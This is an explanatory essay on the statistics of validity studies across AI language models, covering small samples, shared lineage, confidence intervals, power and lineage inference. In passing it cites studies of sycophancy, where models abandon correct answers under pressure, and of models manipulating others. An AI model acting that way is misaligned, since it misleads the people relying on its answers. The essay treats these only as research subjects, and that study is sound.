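# Small samples and shared lineage in validity studies across AI models

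## What a validity correlation across models measures

A validity study checks whether scores on a test predict something outside the test. For example, employers score applicants on a hiring test and check a year later whether the high scorers turned out to be the better workers. Researchers now do the same with AI language models, because a behavioural test can take minutes while the behaviour people care about is slow, expensive or risky to observe. The calculation is the same, but an employer may have hundreds of applicants, each a separate person, while a study of AI models usually has a few dozen models, many of which descend from one another or from common sources.

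Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players play several rounds and can reward or punish each other's earlier choices. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play this game and 37 others. The standard version lasted ten rounds. Each player earned 3 points when both cooperated and 1 when both defected; when only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned 0. A model's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which it cooperates. Affonso's headline rates pool four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with six related games, and they range from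 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a researcher also builds teams from copies of each model, gives every team a joint project and a shared budget, and records how often each model's teams finish before the money runs out. The validity correlation is the correlation between the cooperation rate and this finishing rate, with one data point per model.

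Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran a similar study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, with six group games instead of the prisoner's dilemma. They had 41 open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers set in training, anyone can download) play the games. Teams made up of copies of each model then analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report, sharing a single pool of credits. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for completeness, quality and accuracy. In one of the games, O-Ring, players withdraw units from a common pool to do their own part well, but every unit they take lowers what all the teams can produce. Models that withdrew more in that game wrote worse reports on all three measures.

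### The terms, on six invented models

The table below is a constructed example: six models, two from each of three families.

| Model | Family | Cooperation rate (%) | Projects finished within budget (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | A | 70 | 80 |
| A2 | A | 66 | 74 |
| B1 | B | 40 | 50 |
| B2 | B | 38 | 62 |
| C1 | C | 10 | 55 |
| C2 | C | 16 | 45 |

The *predictor* is the test score under study, here the cooperation rate, which is 70 for A1. The *criterion* is the outcome that the score should predict, here the share of projects finished within budget, which is 80 for A1. A *run* is one trial of one model, such as a single ten-round game. A1 adds one point to the chart whether its 70 is an average of 50 runs or 5,000.

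A *model* is one particular trained system, which Trott (2025) defines in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* as a combination of an architecture, a set of starting parameters and a training dataset. A *model family* is a group of versions or sizes released as one line, such as Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and the *developer* is the organisation that trained them. The 41 models of Kumar and colleagues fall into 12 families from nine developers. Alibaba supplied 15 of the 41, across Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. *Lineage* is broader and covers whatever a model inherits from earlier models or shared sources, whether weights, another model's outputs, training data or post-training methods. For example, ten of the 41 entries are five sets of weights, each entered in two modes.

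The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table it is 0.87. The *Spearman correlation* does the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether models that rank high on one measure also rank high on the other. Here it is 0.71. The two correlations differ because family A scores far above the rest on both measures. Without A1 and A2, the Pearson correlation among the other four models drops to 0.34.

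A 95% *confidence interval* is a range constructed so that, over many repeated studies, 95 in 100 such ranges contain the true value. For a correlation of 0.87 across six unrelated models, it runs from about 0.18 to 0.99. In a real example with 28 models, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) correlated a general index of capability with the accuracy of models' long-range forecasts in a simulated strategy game. The Spearman correlation was −0.42, meaning that more capable models tended to forecast worse, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to almost none.

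*Power* is the probability that a study detects an association of a given size if it exists. With 28 unrelated models and a true correlation of 0.4, power is a little over one half at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so the study would miss the correlation almost half the time.

Finally, the *intraclass correlation* is the share of a quantity's variance that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 when a model's family doesn't help predict its score and 1 when all members of a family score the same. In the table, the two members of each family cooperate at rates within 6 points of each other, while the family averages are 68, 39 and 13. The intraclass correlation is 0.99 for the predictor and 0.79 for the criterion. A2's score can be roughly guessed from A1's, so adding A2 to the sample provides much less information than adding an unrelated model would.

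### Noise in the scores and the choice of models

Affonso estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5 per cent from 72 runs, with a 95% interval from 63.8 to 79.3. Gemini 3 Flash, with 549 runs, has an interval less than half as wide, from 53.8 to 59.7, although the two models varied about equally from one run to the next. Paying for more runs reduces this noise in the scores, and four times as many runs halve the width of the interval. The number needed can be small. Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations per model in each basic game setting and found that about 20 would have given a reliable score. If it isn't corrected for, noise makes the position of every point on the chart less certain and tends to pull the correlation towards zero, so they treated each game score as an imprecise measurement of a hidden true value.

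But more runs will not correct for a difference in conditions. In Affonso's study, the nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, while the 16 cheaper ones also played each other and themselves. Some of the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano may therefore come from the difference in opponents.

The other uncertainty comes from which models are on the chart. Even if every score in the constructed table were exact, after a million runs each, the interval from 0.18 to 0.99 would stay the same, because its width comes from having six points. A different six models would have produced a different correlation, and more runs on these six can't show how different.

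A long data file can obscure how few models a study covers. Kumar and colleagues completed 17,388 simulations of the science task and grouped them into 3,473 rows, one for each combination of model and condition. They acknowledge that a model's game scores are the same in all its rows, so their main predictors vary only between models. But the equation that links games to reports has no term for a model's own level, meaning the part of its performance that neither the games nor the control variables explain. It therefore treats the roughly 85 rows per model as independent evidence. They estimate that one standard deviation more withdrawal in the O-Ring game goes with a drop of 0.232 in completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of −0.254 to −0.210. That interval looks far narrower than 41 models can support.

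Resampling does not make up for a small number of models. Merrill and colleagues obtained their interval with a bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on many random redraws from the existing data. The interval gives an idea of how much the correlation could vary in a sample of 28 models, but redrawing adds no data from other models.

Ordinary benchmark comparisons can ignore how the models were chosen because their claims are narrower. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions. The analysis uses random effects for questions, treating them as a sample from a larger set of possible questions, and fixed effects for models, treating those six as the only ones of interest. This is the right choice for ranking six models. In a validity correlation, however, the models are the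 sample.

### Which models the claim is about

Trott, who writes about research into the internal mechanisms of models, observes that the field has no clear principles for what would make a sample of language models representative, so researchers struggle to name the population they are studying. In his own experiment he settled for about the simplest population available, copies of four small models that differ only in their random starting point. Validity studies cannot settle for that, because their users want to know about models that differ in much more than their starting point.

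If the claim covers only the models tested, the correlation describes those models. For the six models in the table it is 0.87, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the scores. If the claim covers all current models, the study needs either a representative sample or a complete count. A complete count is feasible for frontier models, since there are at most a few dozen, and it eliminates sampling error. Kumar and colleagues chose open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters that could call tools. They left out frontier models so that their two graders would never grade their own outputs. Applying their finding to Claude or the largest GPT models therefore requires extrapolation.

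A buyer who reads the study a year later will often be choosing among models released after it, and a regulator who writes a minimum cooperation score into a rule applies it to models that do not exist yet. For these readers, even a complete set of today's models is a sample of what the industry's training methods can produce. Suppose exactly 25 frontier models exist, a researcher tests all of them, and the correlation is 0.5. That figure has no sampling error as a description of those 25 models, but as an estimate for the process that will produce next year's models, it has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, even assuming the 25 are unrelated.

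Models are not drawn at random from a population, which makes the interval's meaning less clear. The interval assumes that future models will come out of the same process as present ones. If the process changes, the true uncertainty is larger, so it is best to read the interval as a minimum.

Cooperation rates can change a lot between model generations. In Affonso's data, the rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini), while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8 (Gemini 3). Cooperation may still predict budget-sharing, since budget-sharing may have shifted too, but a correlation from one generation is weak evidence about the next until somebody checks.

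### How models come to be related

Models are most directly related when they share base weights. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, and then they or others fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 public models that all have the same architecture, Llama-7B. Six were trained from scratch and are unrelated to each other despite the shared architecture. The others are fine-tunes of those six, so the 21 models form six separate family trees. A study that counted all 21 as separate subjects would have only six independent starting points.

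Versions of one model that differ in mode or in the last stage of training are even more closely related. An *instruct* version has gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and a *reasoning* or *thinking* version works through a problem at length before it answers. The five double entries in Kumar and colleagues' list are pairs of this sort, with identical weights. Affonso entered Claude Haiku 4.5 twice, with and without thinking, and got cooperation rates of 39.3 and 39.8 per cent. Closely related versions can also perform differently. Merrill and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of two Llama 3.1 models and found that post-training had made forecasts of runaway growth worse at both sizes.

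Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, creates ties between models that their family names don't show. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small versions of its R1 reasoning model, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Each therefore has some of R1's behavior as well as weights derived from another developer's model.

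Pretraining data create a looser link among more models, since most developers draw on the same public web. Affonso suggests that shared pretraining data explain why his 25 models scored so alike on coordination games, between 0.62 and 0.85, but he did not test this.

The last tie between models is a developer's post-training recipe, which it may apply across sizes and generations. In Affonso's study, all four of Anthropic's frontier models had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. He attributes this to Anthropic's training methods but concedes that his data cannot establish the cause. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, so a common developer does not guarantee resemblance. The effect of a common developer has to be measured separately for the predictor and the criterion.

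Validity studies across models therefore have three problems. They include too few models, many of the models are related and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, and the models differ in release date, developer and capability all at once. Merrill and colleagues warn that their capability index varies with release date, post-training, architecture and developers' alignment practices, and that a correlation across families cannot show which of these is responsible. Kumar and colleagues raise the same concern about their games, because a more capable model may both play better and write better reports even if cooperation contributes nothing.

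## How much a correlation across few models can show

The calculations in this section assume that the models are unrelated and their scores have no noise. Real models share ancestry, which reduces the information they provide, so these figures are the best case for a study of a given size.

### Intervals and sample sizes

Uncertainty around a correlation is lopsided, because a correlation cannot go above 1. A true 0.9 may come out as 0.6 in a small sample but never as 1.2. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale:

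z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On the z scale, estimates are roughly normally distributed around the true value, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Converting r to z, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting both results back gives a 95% interval for the correlation.

Suppose 12 models give a correlation of 0.5 between cooperation rate and projects finished within budget. Then z is 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The interval on the z scale is 0.549 ± 0.653, or −0.104 to 1.203, which converts back to correlations of −0.10 to 0.83. The same correlation across 41 models, the number Kumar and colleagues tested, gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.70. The square of a correlation is the share of the criterion's variance that the predictor accounts for, so with 41 models cooperation might account for anywhere from 5 to 49 per cent of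 the variance in finishing rates.

The same standard error gives the number of models a study needs. For 80% power at the 5 per cent level, the true z has to lie 2.80 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance at all, and the other 0.84 are there so that four estimates in five clear the bar rather than half of them. Solving for n gives:

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, a study needs about 85 models. It needs about 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 14 for 0.7. Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models, and a new study would need about 43 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation that strong.

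The table works this out for panels of different sizes.

| Models | 95% interval around an observed 0.5 | Smallest correlation that reaches significance | Power if the true correlation is 0.3 | Power if it is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.63 | 14% | 33% |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.58 | 16% | 40% |
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 | 0.51 | 20% | 50% |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 | 0.40 | 31% | 75% |
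| 41 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 0.31 | 49% | 93% |

### Why significant results come out too large

With 12 models, only a correlation above about 0.58 reaches significance. If the true correlation is 0.3, about one in six studies of this size will have a significant result. Those significant estimates will all be nearly twice the true value or more, and will average about 0.67.

This matters most when a second team uses the first result to plan its own study. A team that takes the correlation of 0.67 at face value would calculate that 15 models are enough. But if the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 15 models has a 20 per cent chance of finding a significant result. If it doesn't find one, people may conclude that the first finding was spurious when it was only exaggerated.

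Statistically significant results overestimate the true correlation less as the number of models grows, but the problem remains at the sample sizes researchers can usually manage. If the true correlation is 0.3, about half of studies with 41 models will reach the 0.31 needed for significance, and their estimates will average a little over 0.4.

Testing several predictors raises the chance of finding a spurious correlation. Comparing scores on six games with three outcomes gives 18 correlations. If none of the associations were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60 per cent chance that at least one was significant at the 0.05 level. With 12 models, any significant correlation would have an absolute value of about 0.58 or more.

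### Permutation tests and their floor

Fisher's method assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with five or six models. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. It keeps each model's predictor score fixed and recomputes the correlation for every possible assignment of the criterion scores to the models. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

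With four models there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, written 4!. Even if the four line up perfectly, the real order is one of the 24, and the exact reverse is equally extreme in the other direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, and no result from four models can be significant at the 5 per cent level. (This is exact for rank correlations. For Pearson correlations it holds when the tester doubles the one-sided p-value, as is common.)

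The smallest two-sided p-value that a rank correlation across n models can reach is 2/n!. For five models this is 0.017, but only a perfect ranking reaches it, and swapping two neighbouring models raises the p-value to 0.083. If the study also corrects for having tested three correlations, even a perfect ranking of five models can't bring the corrected p-value below 0.05. From seven models, where the minimum is 0.0004, this limit no longer matters and low power becomes the main obstacle.

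### A correlation of −0.95 that its authors withdrew

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, had seven models play 1,855 games to try to measure how well models reason about other minds. In one game, Text-Dixit, a storyteller gives a clue to one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident its partner will be in guessing the scene. In another, Strategic Claim, each player draws a number from one to six, claims that number or a higher one, and chooses how high a rival's claim must be before challenging it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated the models on each game from wins and losses, much as chess players are rated.

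The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that ratings on these two games correlated at −0.95 across the seven models, with a p-value of 0.0009. It presented this as a trade-off between empathic and adversarial reasoning. The arithmetic above would have given no reason to doubt the correlation, since the Fisher interval for −0.95 with seven models runs from −0.99 to −0.69.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then went back to the raw responses and published a corrected version. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reasoning models often used all of these tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty or truncated answer. In these cases the parser, the program that turns a model's text into a move, recorded a default move as the model's choice. In Strategic Claim, the default was to claim 1 and challenge any claim of 5 or more. This default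 made up 99.5 per cent of the records for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

The same thing happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where empty responses were recorded as defections by default. These made up 78 per cent of Kimi K2's moves. The first version had described Kimi K2 as a strategic defector that dominated its cooperative opponents, although it had not answered in most rounds. Among valid responses, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent throughout the game, while the uncorrected records showed it falling to 76 per cent. Anyone who uses a cooperation rate as a predictor should check for this first, because counting empty responses as defections will make models that reason slowly look uncooperative.

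The correlation of −0.95 weakened in two steps. The original ratings depended on the order in which the program processed the games, and they included games that models played against themselves. A better rating method brought the correlation to −0.81. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then dropped every model that had given valid answers in fewer than half of its moves in a game. Four models remained with usable ratings in both games, and their correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. With four models, the p-value cannot be below 0.083, so the authors withdrew the claim and wrote that their data could neither establish nor refute a trade-off.

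Removing the two silent models would not have been enough to correct the correlation. The original ratings of the four remaining models still give a correlation of −0.98, because easy wins over the silent models had inflated their Strategic Claim ratings by 43 to 176 points. Recalculating the ratings from valid games weakened the correlation to −0.36.

The corrected paper's interval for the intermediate correlation of −0.81, from −0.93 to −0.54, came from resampling games, so it covers noise in the ratings. The Fisher interval, which covers uncertainty from the choice of the seven models, is −0.97 to −0.15. Neither interval could have revealed the parser fault, because both were calculated as if the recorded moves were real. Such faults also matter more in a small panel, because two affected models can decide the result among seven but rarely among a hundred.

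### The ten-model rule

Studies that compare tests across models often cite a minimum of ten models, which comes from Perlitz, Gera and colleagues' 2024 paper *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (also published in 2025 as a workshop paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*). To find out when it is safe to say that two benchmarks rank models alike, they used results for more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, drew random subsets of the models and recomputed the agreement each time. With small subsets, the standard deviation of the agreement approached 0.25. For two chat benchmarks, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, agreement ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models chosen.

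They recommend at least ten models, preferably more, picked at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. Choosing models this way cut the standard deviation of agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.20. They also recommend comparing against an average of several benchmarks and judging agreement relative to other benchmarks instead of by a fixed cut-off. Together, these two further steps brought the standard deviation down to 0.10.

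The ten-model rule works reasonably well for comparing general benchmarks, which it was written for. These tend to agree strongly, and an observed correlation of 0.9 across ten models has an interval from 0.62 to 0.98, which is enough to show that two benchmarks agree. A behavioural test and a real outcome will usually be less closely related. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has an interval from −0.19 to 0.86, and a study has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.79. The rule is based on how much results vary between subsets and includes no power calculation. I would therefore not compute a correlation with fewer than ten models, but I wouldn't assume that ten are enough to make one informative.

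Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, cite the rule and go somewhat beyond it. They ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models to see whether the tests rank the models alike. They calculate a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation whose true value is near zero, and claim only that 15 models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, which is about right. Across the eight tests that gave stable scores, the mean correlation was 0.25, with an interval over models from 0.00 to 0.50. The interval is wide even though the mean averages 28 pairs of tests, because every pair rests on the same 15 models.

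In the same study, a small difference in correlation separated a significant result from a non-significant one. The researchers checked whether each persuasion test simply tracks general capability. They found that 95 per cent of random orderings of 15 models give a correlation weaker than 0.52. One test correlated with capability at 0.58 (p = 0.024) and another at 0.50 (p = 0.056). The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.10 to 0.84 and −0.02 to 0.81, so the two results are practically the same.

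Larger panels are possible when the test is cheap to run. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) covers 114 models answering multiple-choice questions, after screening out models whose answers were too alike. A panel of 114 unrelated models would have 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.26. Running 114 models through long team projects would cost far more.

### Single models and the range of the panel

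One unusual model can create a correlation. Suppose 11 models show no association, and a twelfth lies three standard deviations above the others' average on both measures. The correlation across all 12 is then 0.43. Adding the same outlier to 24 models with no association gives 0.26, and adding it to 40 gives 0.18.

The usual check is to recompute the correlation with each model left out in turn. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then told them that their answers were wrong. The paper reports a correlation of −0.16 between each model's initial tendency to call reviews genuine and how often it gave up a correct answer under this pressure. Recomputing the correlation from the published scores gives 0.54 without GPT-4.1 and −0.70 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the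 four valid models of Pechon-Elkins and Chun, the correlation of −0.36 becomes 0.85 without Gemini 2.0 and −0.98 without Claude Haiku. In both studies, removing one particular model reverses the sign of the correlation.

A large change in the correlation when one model is left out is no reason to drop that model. With only six models, a researcher who drops some after seeing the result can get almost any correlation. This applies even if Jittham is right to suggest that GPT-4.1, which called 92.5 per cent of the reviews genuine at the start, had little room to drift further. It is better to report the correlation for all six models along with the lowest and highest leave-one-out correlations.

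Refusals can also make a model an outlier. In the persuasion study, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play one of the games at all, and the researchers scored its refusals as zero. Leaving out refused or empty attempts raised the mean agreement between tests by 0.09, of which 0.054 came from Claude Fable 5.1's refusals in that game.

The spread of the panel matters as well, even when no single model stands out. Suppose the criterion rises with the predictor at the same rate everywhere, with the same scatter around the line. If the predictor's standard deviation in the chosen panel is u times its standard deviation among all models, a correlation of r among all models becomes

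r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

in the panel. If r is 0.5 and the panel has half the full spread, the expected correlation is 0.28. If the researcher picks mostly very high and very low scorers, so that the spread doubles, it is 0.76. Affonso's four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated at almost identical rates, so a study of those four would find next to nothing however well cooperation predicts teamwork across the industry.

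Deliberately choosing models with extreme cooperation scores is a legitimate way to gain statistical power. The estimated slope, meaning how many more projects a model finishes for each extra point of cooperation, stays the same on average, so a study can report it without misleading readers. The correlation, however, applies only to a panel chosen that way.

Perlitz and colleagues found this effect in benchmark data. Rankings agreed less across benchmarks for models with neighbouring ranks than for random sets of the same size, and agreement also fell as the comparison narrowed from the top 15 models to the top five. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a mean correlation between persuasion tests of 0.35 among ten smaller models and 0.00 among five frontier models. Five models are too few to show that agreement at the frontier is really zero, but the results show that much of the overall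 correlation of 0.25 comes from the smallest models ranking as the least persuasive across tests. A regulator concerned with frontier models needs the correlation among those models, which will usually be based on very few of them.

### Ranks or scores

Many benchmark studies use Kendall's tau as well as the Pearson and Spearman correlations. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For the six invented models from the previous section, tau is 0.60, lower than either the Pearson or Spearman correlation.

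Perlitz and colleagues compared the Pearson correlation and tau across many pairs of benchmarks and found that Pearson was typically about 0.2 higher. On their fitted line, a tau of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. Yet some published studies have used the same threshold, such as 0.8, for both. A claim that a test "passes" at 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

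A rank correlation limits the influence of extreme scores and works when the relationship is steady but curved, but it ignores the distances between scores. Anthropic's four models differ by 2.5 points in Affonso's data, less than the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.6's score, so their order is mostly noise. A rank correlation still gives each step between them the same weight as a 30-point gap. A single model can also change the result substantially. The Spearman correlation across Jittham's six models is −0.09, but it is 0.60 without GPT-4.1. Researchers can avoid the temptation to keep whichever coefficient is larger by choosing one before seeing the data and then reporting the other as well.

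### When the result is not significant

Jittham's correlation of −0.16 has a p-value of 0.77 and an approximate interval from −0.85 to 0.70. In an appendix, the paper rightly calls the result inconclusive and says that it is not evidence against the proposed ceiling effect. The paper estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, but advises future studies to use at least 15 to 20, which would give them power of only about 50 to 64 per cent. Another appendix uses the same coefficient to claim that initial credulity does not straightforwardly predict giving in to pressure, which a sample of six models can't support.

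Pechon-Elkins and Chun also withdrew a claim of this type. They first reported correlations near zero between the strategic games and an auction game, and took them as evidence that the games measured more than general strategic skill. In the corrected data, the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.43 in absolute value. None was significant with six models, and they concluded that the auction data could neither support nor refute the claim.

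Averaging across many tests only partly makes up for having few models. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a study by Zaman and colleagues (2026) that ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of six environments. The rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. But if one treats ranks like ordinary scores, a standard interval for the average agreement runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.55, so the data also fit a moderately stable propensity.

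To show that an association is absent or small, researchers have to state in advance what counts as small and then obtain a confidence interval that lies entirely inside that range. Suppose they decide that a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 would make a cooperation test useless for choosing models. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would fit inside those limits only with 44 or more models. Limits of −0.5 and 0.5 would require 16. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of 12 models would still give a non-significant result about 60 per cent of the time, so a developer whose model scored badly on the test could not use such a result to prove that the score doesn't matter.

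## Measuring how related the models are

The intervals and sample sizes in the previous section hold only for unrelated models. To adjust them, a researcher has to decide which models count as related and then estimate how similar related models are on the predictor and on the criterion.

### Four ways to group models

The simplest way to measure relatedness is to group models by family name, since the names are public and hard to dispute. This sorts the 41 models of Kumar and colleagues into 12 groups. But it treats Alibaba's Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as three unrelated families, although Alibaba probably reused much of its data and methods across them.

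Grouping by developer puts those three together and leaves nine groups. It accounts for shared in-house data and training recipes, which developers rarely publish, but it misses ties between developers. For example, it would treat the small R1 models that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama weights as related to each other but unrelated to Qwen and Llama.

Another option is to group models that share base weights. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, a developer can name a model's base on its *model card*, the page that describes it. However, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that this entry is optional and unverified. It can be wrong by accident, for example when a third party uploads a copy of someone else's model. Even a perfect record of shared weights would miss other relationships between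 models. Developers usually train the sizes of a family separately, so Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B would count as unrelated. The record would also miss distillation, because a distilled model can start from any weights.

NVIDIA has built some Nemotron models on Meta's Llama weights and trained others from scratch. Kumar and colleagues tested four, which they list under short names such as nemotron-nano-8b without a base model. The list doesn't show whether any of them belongs with Llama, so their model cards are worth checking. The answer makes little difference in this panel, because even if all four descended from Llama, the effective number of models worked out below would only fall from 13.5 to 12.7.

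The last option is to compare the models' outputs, which doesn't depend on disclosure. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no public link between the two. The figure was lower, at 97 per cent, for a Llama 3.2 vision model and the Llama 3.1 text model it seems to be based on. Anyone grouping by family, developer or model card would have counted the Google and Writer models as independent data points.

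Output similarity measures resemblance without identifying its cause. Two models may answer alike because they share weights, were trained on the same web pages, or both do well on the test.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured this using three datasets: the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so for the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most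 of which have ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

Comparing models' agreement with random guessing can overstate how related they are, since almost all models are prone to some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each question, it measures how often the other models in the panel pick the same wrong answer, and looks for agreement above that rate. This baseline suits a validity study better, because the study has less evidence when some models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. If all models resembled each other equally, the resemblance would shift every point on the chart together and leave the correlation unchanged.

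Kim and colleagues ran a regression on pairs of models to find out which pairs agree most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with another 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed 5.0 points more than two average ones. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. By the HELM estimates, two accurate models from different developers would agree on about 74 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and two average models from the same developer on about 62 per cent. In the résumé task, the effect of a shared developer was small and not significant.

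The reported standard errors on HELM are between 0.001 and 0.005, which is surprisingly small for 71 models. Each model appears in 70 pairs, so the 2,485 pairs are far from independent, and the estimates are probably less precise than they look. This imprecision is less likely to account for the large gap between the effects of accuracy and developer on HELM.

Newer work on frontier models supports the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models as judges, which pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs with known answers, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge averaged only 0.07. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair barely changed the correlation between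 frontier judges.

Two other studies found that models' errors correlate strongly even across developers or model families, though the questions themselves account for some of this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 over 568 questions. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 in analyses that reduced the influence of extreme items, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

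Grouping models by family understates their dependence if accurate models resemble each other across developers. For example, a hypothetical panel might have 12 frontier models, two from each of six developers, and 12 small models, two from each of six other developers. If the two models from each developer correlate at 0.7 on both predictor and criterion, and models from different developers are unrelated, the panel is equivalent to about 16 unrelated models. If frontier models from different developers also correlate at 0.4 on both measures, it is equivalent to only 10 or 11.

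It's less clear whether this happens with cooperation. All the evidence above comes from questions where a model can be right or wrong, and training pushes every developer's models towards the right answers. Nothing similar pushes them towards one cooperation rate, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models in Affonso's study had very different rates. Models are more likely to converge on a criterion such as report quality, which depends heavily on capability.

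### Inferring family trees from outputs

Output similarity can also be turned into a family tree. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, did this by borrowing a method that geneticists use to trace how populations are related. In their analogy, each model is a population, each prompt is a gene, and the different ways of continuing the prompt are the variants of that gene, called alleles. The algorithm works as follows:

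1. Choose the prompts. Yax and colleagues took lines from collections of maths text or code and cut each off at a random point between the 20th and 100th character. The prompts have to produce some disagreement. Every model continues "May the force be with" in the same way, so that prompt can't tell models apart.
2. Have each model continue each prompt several times. They settled on 128 prompts and 32 attempts each, or 4,096 short queries per model.
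3. Keep only the first four characters of each continuation. Models divide text into tokens differently, and one may write "Biden" as one token where another uses two. Comparing characters stops this from counting as a difference.
4. Calculate the similarity of each pair of models from how often they chose the same continuations.
5. Convert each similarity S into a distance, −log S.
6. Build the tree by *neighbour joining*. This repeatedly joins the two models that are closest, after allowing for how far each is from all the others, until every model is on one tree.

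The similarity in step 4 is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

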